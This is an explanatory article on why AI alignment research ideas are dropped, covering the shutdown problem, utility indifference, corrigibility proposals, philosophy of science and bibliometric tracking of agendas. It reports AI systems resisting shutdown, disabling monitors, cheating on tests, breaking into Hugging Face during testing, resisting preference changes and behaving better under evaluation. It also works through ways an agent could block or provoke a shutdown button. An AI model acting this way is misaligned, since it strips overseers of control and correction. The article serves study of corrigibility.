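# Why AI alignment research ideas are abandoned

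## AI alignment and its research agendas

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) traces concern about this problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Organised research on the problem began in 2000. Since then, researchers have pursued a long series of ideas for solving it and dropped many of them, often without announcing a conclusion about whether they worked.

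"Alignment" covers several aims that can conflict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three: getting AI to carry out tasks reliably, keeping it from worsening harmful social trends, and preventing very capable systems from pursuing goals of their own against human interests. Someone with the first aim will welcome a method that stops a chatbot from inventing facts, but someone with the third may object because it also makes a possibly hostile system more competent. The phrase "AI alignment" came into use around 2016 among researchers concerned with takeover by advanced AI, and most of the older ideas in the field come from that tradition.

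Definitions of alignment often include an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of researchers, states that scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, and that current research therefore deals in practice only with behaviour.

### The basic technical terms

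Early work usually described an AI system by its utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An agent with utility function U takes the action a that maximizes the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes o, where P(o | a) is the probability of o given a. Economists use the same model for a rational person. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to illustrate how such an agent could be dangerous. If U counts only paperclips, a sufficiently able agent has reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who interferes.

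Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The reward function is part of the training process, while a utility function describes the goals a trained agent pursues, and the two can differ. A system may earn reward in ways its designers never intended (reward hacking). It may also do well in training and then competently pursue the wrong goal in a new setting.

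A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word of a text. Older models each served a single purpose, such as translation. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, could add numbers, summarise and answer questions given only a written instruction or a few examples. Because such a model is trained to continue text, it may not do what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it more likely to. People compare the model's outputs and mark the better ones, a second network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly.

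### What a research agenda is

A research agenda consists of a problem, a favoured approach to it, and a group of people committed to that approach. Debate, for example, addresses the problem that people cannot directly check an AI's work on tasks too hard for them. In this approach, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, on the hypothesis that true claims are, in the limit, easier to argue for convincingly than false ones. The people working on debate are mainly at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

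Few agendas have clear boundaries. Arb Research, a firm that surveys the field every year, sorted the technical work of the twelve months to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. It said the work in an agenda may share similar methods, similar aims or simply a set of leaders and collaborators. Agendas also vary greatly in size. "Iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of a model's outputs after its main training, occupied the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff. Work on heuristic explanations, which aims to explain a neural network's behaviour mathematically and so predict its rare extreme behaviour, occupied between one and ten.

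Those two agendas also rest on different guesses about the future. Iterative alignment makes sense if dangerous abilities arrive gradually and a model cannot deceive its trainers on its first attempt. Work on heuristic explanations is meant for the worst case, in which a capable system hides what it is doing. A researcher can therefore leave an agenda because they changed their mind about how hard alignment will be, even if they learned nothing new about the agenda's methods.

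### Why decisive tests are rare

For most of the field's history, the systems it was concerned with did not exist, so researchers could not test their ideas and had to reason about models of such systems instead. One example is the shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and others set out in the mid-2010s. An AI that maximises expected utility will resist being switched off if shutdown has too low a utility compared with the alternatives. If the utility is too high, the AI has an incentive to make its overseers press the off switch. If the utilities are set so that the AI is indifferent, then, as Burden et al. describe the result, it does best by taking large risks and forcing a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. None of these settings makes the AI corrigible, meaning open to correction by its overseers.

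The result is clear for utility maximisers, but its bearing on real machines depends on whether advanced AI will resemble them. Burden et al. point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously behave like utility maximisers. In 2015, neither side of this disagreement could cite an actual machine as evidence.

Experiments on existing systems have a related weakness, because they use substitutes. Jha and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish "alignment" as a high-level ideal from the proxies they measure in the laboratory. When an experiment on a small model gives disappointing results, a defender of the idea can always reply, sometimes correctly, that a more capable model would behave differently. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* calls the field pre-paradigmatic, which in the philosophy of science means that its members do not yet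 share methods and standards for judging one another's results.

Some of the feared behaviour had occurred by 2026. In July, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The evaluation organisation METR classed this as a misalignment incident. Großmann quotes reasoning in which one agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but noted that its peers were doing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge to safety testing.

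Researchers now have behaviour to test, but the tests can be unreliable because a model that can tell an evaluation from real use may behave better in the evaluation. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which models trained further on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Großmann, who is sceptical of the whole enterprise, also argues that outcomes alone are weak evidence of whether a system is aligned, since an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. The non-profit FAR.AI reports more mundane shortcomings in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), including evaluations that run on a fraction of the computing power of real deployment and benchmarks on which models have overtaken the expert graders.

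### An outline chronology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the field's first organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its early stated mission was to create a self-improving "Friendly" AI, one whose actions would on the whole benefit humanity. Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) proposed that such a machine should carry out humanity's wishes as they would be "if we knew more, thought faster", and only where people's improved wishes would agree. At Oxford, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute studied risks to human survival from 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the arguments about AI risk to a wide public. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on research later called agent foundations,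 which uses mathematics and philosophy to study what goal-directed agents are and how they should reason. One of its problems was how an agent that rewrites its own program could prove that its successor would keep the same goals. Researchers call agents that can do this "tiling" agents.

Between about 2016 and 2021, alignment researchers turned their attention to systems that learn. Neural networks had improved rapidly since 2012, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with Dario Amodei as lead author, described safety problems in terms of such systems. Some researchers designed impact measures, which penalise a reinforcement-learning agent for large side effects. Paul Christiano argued for prosaic alignment, research which assumes that advanced AI will use roughly today's machine-learning methods. Researchers in this period hoped to achieve scalable oversight, meaning ways for people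 to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check directly. Around 2018 the main proposals were debate, Christiano's iterated amplification and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it among AI assistants, a new system learns to imitate the person and assistants together, and the cycle repeats with the new system as the assistant. In recursive reward modelling, AI helps people judge the outputs on which they train the next AI. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that the three were perhaps equivalent and that alignment researchers discussed amplification by far the most. MIRI started a new research programme in 2017 and kept most of it private.

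Language models became the main object of study from about 2021. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The InstructGPT paper described models that are untruthful, toxic or unhelpful as "not aligned with their users", a much more ordinary sense of "aligned" than the one current in 2016. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. By then Dario and Daniela Amodei and others had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Christiano had left to found the Alignment Research Center. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, grew quickly, and sparse autoencoders were among its most popular tools after 2023. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team studied weak-to-strong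 generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. That year the Future of Humanity Institute also closed, and MIRI shifted its main work from technical research to communication and policy.

In 2025 and 2026 the field became more empirical and more modest in its aims. Interpretability researchers increasingly applied simple tools to specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. Researchers in AI control, an agenda associated with the non-profit Redwood Research, assume that a model may be misaligned and look for ways to get useful work from it anyway. Some researchers concluded that existing methods might be enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and in January 2026 David Dalrymple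 of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), by contrast, argues that alignment is not yet good enough to hand the work over to AI systems, that no single clever idea will make it so, and that improvement will take many rounds of experiment.

### Organisations and funders

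AI companies now employ most alignment researchers. Anthropic's researchers study interpretability and test models for deception and sabotage. Google DeepMind works on debate and interpretability, among other things. OpenAI has teams for alignment, safety systems and preparedness against severe risks, although Arb Research found no public alignment agenda for the company in late 2025. Outside the companies, METR measures how long and complex a task an AI can complete by itself, and Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. The Alignment Research Center works on heuristic explanations. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley studies how machines can learn what people want. The UK AI Security Institute evaluates new models and has an alignment team.

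The investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for much of the early research. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and soon became the largest donor. In 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes much of Tallinn's money, and the Long-Term Future Fund gives mainly to individuals. The FTX Future Fund entered the field in 2022 and closed that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 dated events in the field's history, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

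### The cases

The table lists ten ideas whose histories are well enough documented to compare. Staff numbers are Arb Research's estimates, in full-time equivalents, for the year to November 2025.

| Idea | Proposed | Main proponents | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 2004 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | No active technical programme |
| Proofs of goal stability (tiling agents) | 2013 | Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, MIRI | Very small: 1–10 staff |
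| Corrigibility through the utility function | 2014–2015 | Nate Soares and others, MIRI | Small; formal work continues in other forms |
| Impact measures | Main papers 2017–2019 | Stuart Armstrong, Victoria Krakovna, Alexander Turner | Mostly dormant |
| Iterated amplification | About 2016–2018 | Paul Christiano | Dormant as a separate agenda |
| MIRI's private research programme | 2017 | MIRI | Ended |
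| Debate | 2018 | Geoffrey Irving, Christiano, Dario Amodei | Active |
| Heuristic explanations | 2022 | Alignment Research Center | Very small: 1–10 staff |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | 2023 | Anthropic; independent researchers | In use, in a reduced role |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 2023 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Small: 2–20 staff |

Observers give different explanations for why researchers abandon ideas like these. Someone may have shown that the idea could not work, or years of effort may have produced too little. The technology may have changed, the leading advocate may have left, or the funding may have ended. Researchers may also have followed a fashion, or preferred problems whose results other machine-learning researchers could understand and reward. The question is which explanation fits each case.

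## What it means to abandon an idea, and how to tell why

Researchers abandon an idea when they make a lasting cut in the effort they put into it, whether or not anyone has shown it to be wrong. The idea may be as broad as a problem or as narrow as one proposed solution. A solution can fail because of a design flaw and leave the problem unsolved. Researchers drop a problem only if they decide that it will not arise or that nobody can make progress on it.

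An agenda can also end because the people working on it disperse, even if each of them still thinks the problem is important. Or one organisation may stop while others carry on. In late 2025, Arb Research could not name a successor to OpenAI's Superalignment team, but a few researchers were still working on weak-to-strong generalisation. Sometimes only the name changes. According to MIRI's account, reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, its researchers used to say "friendly AI problem" and others said "control problem", before "AI alignment problem" replaced both. A search for papers on Friendly AI would show a decline even where the work continued under a new name.

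Abandoned ideas end up in different states. An idea is refuted if a proof, argument or experiment shows that it cannot do its intended job. Its proponents shelve it if they decide to stop working on it and could explain why. It goes dormant if people stop publishing on it without anyone deciding to stop. And some ideas disappear because they succeed. Training models on people's preferences was once a research proposal, but by 2025 it was routine work for the post-training teams at most AI companies. Nobody at those companies would call it an abandoned alignment agenda, even though it has shrunk as a separate research topic.

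### The shutdown problem and utility indifference

Researchers dropped utility indifference, the best-known solution to the shutdown problem, but kept working on the problem. The solution began with a thought experiment in Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), in which a guard with a finger on a detonator is ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI's obvious countermove is to seize the detonator, but it would have no reason to do so if its utility function valued being blown up and surviving equally. Armstrong showed how to make these values equal without understanding the rest of the utility function. For each world in which the explosion happens, the method subtracts the average utility of all such worlds and adds the average utility of worlds with the same history but no explosion.

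Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied a version of this idea to a toy model with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function, N, scores the agent's ordinary work. Another, S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function that meets five conditions:

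- The agent shuts down after a press.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to cause one.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise it maximises N.

The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one half. The agent can give up one unit of ordinary work either to block the button, which cuts the chance of a press to one tenth, or to provoke the programmers, which raises it to nine tenths. Its expected utilities are as follows.

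| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Either, with the correcting term | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The agent does best by blocking the button if shutdown is worth 4, and by getting someone to press it if shutdown is worth 20. Setting shutdown to exactly 10, the value of ordinary work, removes both incentives only while that value holds. If a setback reduces the value of ordinary work to 6, shutdown becomes the better outcome and the agent has a reason to bring it about.

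The correcting term keeps the two outcomes level. For each first action a, it is

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a],

where E stands for the expected value, and after a press the agent receives S + f(a) instead of S. If shutdown is worth 4 and the agent leaves the button alone, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses. Interference lowers both figures to 9. The agent still shuts down when it should, because f depends only on its first action and cannot affect its choice after the press.

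Soares and colleagues then proved that, until it sees the button pressed, such an agent behaves exactly like an N-maximiser that believes nobody will ever press it. This leads to two failures, the first of which involves other machines the agent may build. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery. Software that obeys shutdown commands takes slightly longer to write, so ordinary work is worth 9.9 with it and 10 without it. If the machinery ignores the button, S falls to −1,000 after a press, but the correcting term rises to 1,010, so the agent still expects 10. It therefore chooses the software that ignores the button, and would do so however little time this saved and however much harm it caused.

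A coin toss illustrates the second failure. Ordinary work is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so an agent that doesn't interfere expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, making the expected value of N given no press 10. The correcting term gives the agent the same 10 if the button is pressed, so it builds the arm. In a more dangerous setting, an agent that could not reach its own button might do something destructive after every bad outcome so that the programmers would press it.

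Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the second failure, but the first seemed to them fundamental to the method. They concluded that perhaps no simple combination of N and S would work, and they expected the eventual theory of corrigible reasoning to "look nothing like" their own framework. Armstrong had partly anticipated the difficulty with successors in 2010, when he warned that an AI that redesigns itself might not keep its indifference.

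### What happened to the problem

The 2015 paper refuted one formula. MIRI then held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and reported that "nobody came up with a really good idea". In the same account, MIRI denies that the possibilities are exhausted. Others continued to work on variants of indifference. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning algorithms can be safely interruptible, meaning that repeated interruptions do not distort what the system learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that their guarantee covers particular algorithms and holds only in the limit of long training, and still describes a design for stable indifference to correction as an unsolved problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) connects six current agendas with the difficulty of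 corrigibility.

Several newer proposals change the agent's goals more radically. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, recommends agents whose final goal is to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might manipulate people into pressing the button, a danger Soares and colleagues had identified, but consider this less serious than it looks. Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, and so have nothing to gain by lasting longer.

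*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025, revised August 2026) brings indifference back in a different form. The agent first receives the power to refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into blocking such requests. A new reward then scores every action as though the agent had refused, whatever it actually did, which makes it indifferent between refusing and accepting. A small bonus for accepting breaks the tie. If walking straight to a target is worth 10, a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9 and the bonus is 0.1, the agent does best by walking straight there and accepting any request on the way, for a score of 10.1. The agent also gives no weight to future rewards themselves, because the score for each action already includes a prediction of its later consequences.

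Hudson proves that this meets all the 2015 conditions except the one about new agents. An extension meets that one too, if someone can list in advance the actions that create incorrigible agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five conditions across a certain class of decision problems. That theorem doesn't contradict Hudson's result, because it applies to agents that add up discounted future rewards, and Hudson's do not. Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of runs. With the transformed goal, they disabled it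 in 1%. They cheated just as often with either goal, so the change made them accept shutdown without making them honest. An instruction in a prompt is also weaker evidence than a goal acquired in training would be.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) criticizes the problem itself. It examines Thornley's proof that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers what would happen without a press. Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares at all about what people want should change its plans. If this is right, the fear of catastrophe depends on a further premise, that advanced systems will be badly confused about human wishes or largely unconcerned with them.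 Thorstad also argues that solutions make agents perform worse. In a small grid game where pressing a button extends play from two moves to five, an ordinary agent extends the game and collects more coins, while an agent trained on Thornley's principle chooses at random between the short game and the long one. The loss can be made arbitrarily large by adding coins to the long game. Thorstad's first argument, if accepted, is a reason to stop work on every solution, which the failure of utility indifference was not.

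Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would run a script to deactivate them. According to Thorstad's summary, the three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared, which suggests that at least some of it came from confusion about the instructions.

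*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reduced that ambiguity by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of software work and letting the models check each request's digital signature. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models did not comply in 0.8% of responses on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the second set. Some models checked the signature, found it valid and carried on, often citing unfinished work. Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the same tasks was 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied too readily, obeying 26 of 32 shutdown requests that the researchers had planted in files.

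These rates measure whether a model obeys a request after it arrives. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant. The correcting term was introduced solely to counter incentives of that kind, so the experiments do not settle whether it works.

### Accepting, pursuing and stopping

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true or at least as the best one to rely on, from pursuing it, which means spending time developing it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he tied acceptance to how well a research tradition has solved problems so far, and pursuit to how quickly it is improving. A researcher can therefore sensibly rely on an old tradition while working on a young one. *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt,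 1990) criticises the formulation that pursuing a tradition is rational if it is progressing faster than any of its rivals.

On this view, Soares and colleagues were consistent. They never accepted utility indifference as a solution, but pursued it because they expected to learn from its failures. Stopping became reasonable once another approach to the same problem was advancing faster, and it did not imply that indifference was false. Rates of progress are harder to compare when an agenda is neglected. Three people will usually solve fewer problems in a year than 500, so slow progress may reflect a shortage of researchers. Measuring progress per researcher would help only if researchers agreed on what counts as a solved problem, and in alignment they often do not.

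The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole sequences of theories, which he called research programmes. A programme has a "hard core" of central claims that its members refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they revise when predictions fail. It is progressive if the revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the revisions only explain away failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example of Copernican astronomy. If the Earth moves, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year, but nobody detected the shift between 1543 and 1838, when instruments became good enough. Lakatos thought astronomers were right to persist in such cases. Researchers therefore have good reason to leave a programme after a long run of defensive revisions, but not after one contrary result.

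The hard core of MIRI's work on corrigibility was the claim that a capable agent will by default protect its current goals, and that a safe design must remove this incentive rather than block the agent from acting on it. Utility indifference, one of the proposed designs, belonged to the protective belt. The core has had some predictive success. MIRI points to a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences, as MIRI's researchers had long said capable systems would. The proposed designs had no comparable success, at least within MIRI. A Lakatosian could therefore call the programme progressive in explaining the danger but degenerating in its search for a remedy.

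The standard objection is that Lakatos set no time limit. He allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme because it may recover. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* recounts that the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called this "anarchism in disguise" because it never requires scientists to abandon one programme for another. A common reply, which the philosopher Alan Musgrave developed, is that the advice should apply to the scientific community as a whole. Most researchers would be unwise to stay with a degenerating programme, but a few may. This makes the distinction more useful to a funder dividing a budget than to a researcher deciding whether to leave.

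### The traces that causes leave

Why people stopped working on an idea is a separate question from whether stopping was reasonable. Each suggested cause should leave a different pattern in the record.

| Cause | When effort falls | Who leaves first, and the reason they give | Objections and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | Soon after a particular proof or experiment | Specialists, who cite the result | The objection goes unanswered; outsiders stop too |
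| Lack of progress | Gradually, after years of work | Long-serving members, who cite the lack of results | There is no decisive objection; newcomers may still try |
| New technology | After a different kind of system succeeds | People who work with the new systems and call the idea irrelevant | Old arguments still hold on their own assumptions; a few theorists continue |
| Loss of a champion | When one person changes job or mind | The champion, then close collaborators, often without a public reason | The objections are the same as before; few outsiders take over |
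| Loss of funding | When a grant ends or a funder closes | Paid staff, who cite money | People with other income continue |
| Fashion | Quickly, after an equally quick rise | Recent arrivals, who cite a newer topic | Critics had often raised the objections during the boom; the early core stays |
| Pull of mainstream machine learning | Gradually, as jobs and conferences favour other work | Early-career researchers, who cite impact or feedback | Few outsiders ever engaged; independent researchers continue |

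Utility indifference doesn't fit into a single row. Its developers published strong objections to their own formula, which is a sign of refutation. But outsiders kept using indifference in other designs, so the general idea was not refuted. MIRI's workshops are evidence of a lack of progress. The technology also changed, and nobody writes down the utility function of a language model. *The Veto Variable* reports Paul Christiano's alternative suggestion that rewarding deference in training could make corrigibility a stable disposition. MIRI also complains that grant-makers and journal editors struggled to understand the problem, which would point to low legibility, meaning that outsiders could not easily understand the work or judge its success.

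Causes combine like this because each makes the others more likely. When a new technology arrives, work on the old one becomes harder to justify to reviewers. Newcomers then choose other topics, progress slows because fewer people are working on it, and funders who ask for recent results see few. When the last senior researcher finally leaves, the departure may look like the cause of a decline that began years earlier. The order of events helps to separate the causes. If the money ran out two years after most of the staff had left, the loss of funding cannot explain why they left.

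The participants' own explanations are weak evidence, even when they are sincere. People who drift away from a dormant idea seldom write about it, so the surviving accounts come mostly from those with a point to make. MIRI's retrospective on corrigibility is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence. The retrospective treats the failed search as a lesson in how hard alignment is, so MIRI has a reason to blame the problem, while someone with a competing solution has a reason to blame MIRI's framework. Soares and colleagues partly blamed the framework themselves in their 2015 paper. That paper is better evidence of what they believed when the method failed, because they wrote it before anyone knew how the failure would be used in later arguments.

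## Measuring the rise and decline of research topics

Nobody records how researchers spend their time, so people who study the field judge whether an idea has been abandoned by counting papers, citations, forum posts and staff, or by asking researchers for their views. All of these counts can fall while the effort holds steady, and they can rise after the people who began the work have left.

### Papers, citations and posts

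The simplest method is a keyword search, which counts how many papers on the preprint server arXiv use a chosen phrase in their title or abstract each year. Because alignment research has grown so much, these counts mean little without the yearly totals for the whole field. Suppose the field published 200 papers in one year and 800 a few years later, while papers on one topic went from 10 to 20. The number of papers on the topic doubled, but its share of the field fell from 5% to 2.5%.

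A student choosing a subject may care most about the share, since it suggests where the jobs and colleagues will be. But neither figure measures abandonment, which depends on whether the original authors stopped working on the topic. They might have written all 20 of the later papers, or four of the original eight might have left, with the other four writing 5 papers and newcomers writing 15. Telling these cases apart requires tracking what individual authors publish next.

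Keyword searches are also unreliable when researchers change the words they use. Suppose researchers publish 40 papers on a topic every year. In the first year, 36 papers use an old name for it and 4 use a new one, and by the third year these numbers have swapped. A search for the old name would show an 89% decline, even though the number of papers on the topic has not changed. A search term can also be too broad. When Arb Research searched arXiv for "alignment" in 2025, it had to filter out papers on indexing sequences, which use the word in an unrelated sense. It also found that some academics say "steerability" instead. One reader of the firm's first review, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, argued that most of the alignment work that will eventually matter goes on under other labels, such as control theory. If so, keyword counts will miss that work until someone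 notices the connection.

Citations can partly track a topic after its name changes, because papers that use the new name usually still cite the older work. But researchers also cite papers for their history or to disagree with them. Work on the shutdown problem still cites the 2015 paper on corrigibility, although hardly anyone is trying to repair the formula in it. Citations also arrive late, and a few papers are not widely read until decades after publication.

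Posts on the Alignment Forum, a public site where researchers discuss unfinished work, show changes in interest sooner than papers do, because a post can take days to write and a paper months. Readers and authors label posts with topic tags, which makes the posts on a topic easy to count. However, the counts depend on when someone created the tag and how carefully people applied it to older posts. A researcher who joins a company may also stop posting but continue the same work.

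Clustering sorts texts by topic without a list of topics chosen in advance. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers, and then groups the texts whose numbers are similar. Jan Kirchner and colleagues applied this method to alignment papers and forum posts in 2022. It can group texts that use different names for the same idea, but someone still has to choose the number of groups and decide what each is about. Arb Research tried automated clustering for its 2025 review, judged the results poor and went back to sorting by hand.

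### The annual reviews

Arb Research's reviews are the most detailed record of which agendas are active. The first appeared in 2023, followed by *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. A typical entry describes an agenda, explains how it is meant to reduce the danger from AI, and names some of the people, funders and critics involved. It also lists the year's outputs, including papers, blog posts and software, and estimates the number of full-time staff. The reviewers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, and they are not specialists in most of the topics.

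Their rules for including work changed every year. In 2023 they listed every agenda they had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. In 2024 they started from the previous list, searched arXiv and conferences for more, and read the 100 Alignment Forum posts that ranked highest for votes and novelty. They described the test for inclusion as "vibes". The 2025 search was much more systematic. According to *Methodology*, which accompanies the 2025 review, the team collected all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 chosen researchers, and every post on the Alignment Forum. This produced more than 3,000 links. A language model filtered them first, but it missed things, so the team went through the links again by hand.

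The finished 2025 review had about 800 links, compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb Research gives two reasons for the increase: "We looked harder and the field has grown." It puts the field's growth at about 20% a year. If publications grew at that rate, 300 links would have become 360, and the other 440 would come from the wider search. An agenda with twice as many listed outputs in 2025 as in 2024 may therefore not have grown.

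The table tracks eleven agendas across the three reviews. "No entry" means the review does not list the agenda among those with recent outputs. Many of the staff figures, especially for 2023, are guesses that the reviewers marked with a question mark.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | About 1,000 staff, as "prosaic alignment" | 1,000+ staff | 500+ staff |
| AI control | 10 staff | 9 staff, 5 outputs | 5–50 staff, 22 outputs |
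| Sparse autoencoders | Part of interpretability | 10–50 staff, 17 outputs | 44 outputs, as "sparse coding" |
| Mild optimisation | 2 staff | 3 outputs | 4 outputs |
| Assistance games | Listed as "reward learning" | 10+ staff, 5 outputs | 5 outputs |
| Externalised reasoning oversight | 2 outputs | No public outputs | 10–100 staff, 17 outputs, as "chain of thought monitoring" |
| Social-instinct AGI | 1 staff | 1 staff, added after publication | 6 outputs, as "brainlike-AGI safety" |
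| Shard theory | 4 staff | 1–10 staff | No entry |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals | 3 staff | 1–10 staff, 1 output | No entry |
| Concept extrapolation | 4 staff | No entry | No entry |
| Tiling agents | No entry | No entry | 1–10 staff, 4 outputs |

Mild optimisation is the attempt to build an AI that settles for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. The worry is that a powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong goal does more damage the harder it tries. The number of outputs listed for mild optimisation grew from three to four between 2024 and 2025, while its share of all the links fell from about 1% to 0.5%. Outputs on sparse autoencoders rose from 17 to 44, but their share stayed between 5% and 6%. Interpretability researchers were already turning to simpler tools by then, which the count does not reflect.

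In an assistance game, a machine helps a person while learning what the person wants. The agenda had five outputs in both 2024 and 2025, but the total across all agendas grew, so its share fell from about 1.7% to 0.6%. Part of this fall reflects a change in categories. The 2024 entry covered reward learning in general, and in 2025 the reviewers moved much of that into a new entry called "RL safety", which had 11 outputs. With the two entries combined, the share rises slightly, to 2%. The figures for assistance games also leave out RLHF, the most successful part of the idea, because it is classed under iterative alignment, although the 2023 and 2024 reviews call it one of the "industrialised forms" of reward learning.

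The staff estimates are too imprecise to show most changes. The estimate for AI control was 9 people in 2024 and between 5 and 50 in 2025, so its staff may have nearly halved or grown more than fivefold. The estimate for iterative alignment fell from "1,000+" to "500+", but both figures are minimums, so the true number may have risen.

### Renamed, missing and dead agendas

Externalised reasoning oversight was an Anthropic project to train language models to write out their real reasoning in plain English, so that people could check it for signs of deception. In 2024 the reviewers moved it to a list of agendas without public outputs. A year later the idea had a new name, "chain of thought monitoring", with 17 outputs and staff at several companies. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and such models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, so there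 was much more to monitor. Anyone tracking only the old name would have recorded the idea as abandoned in the year before it became popular.

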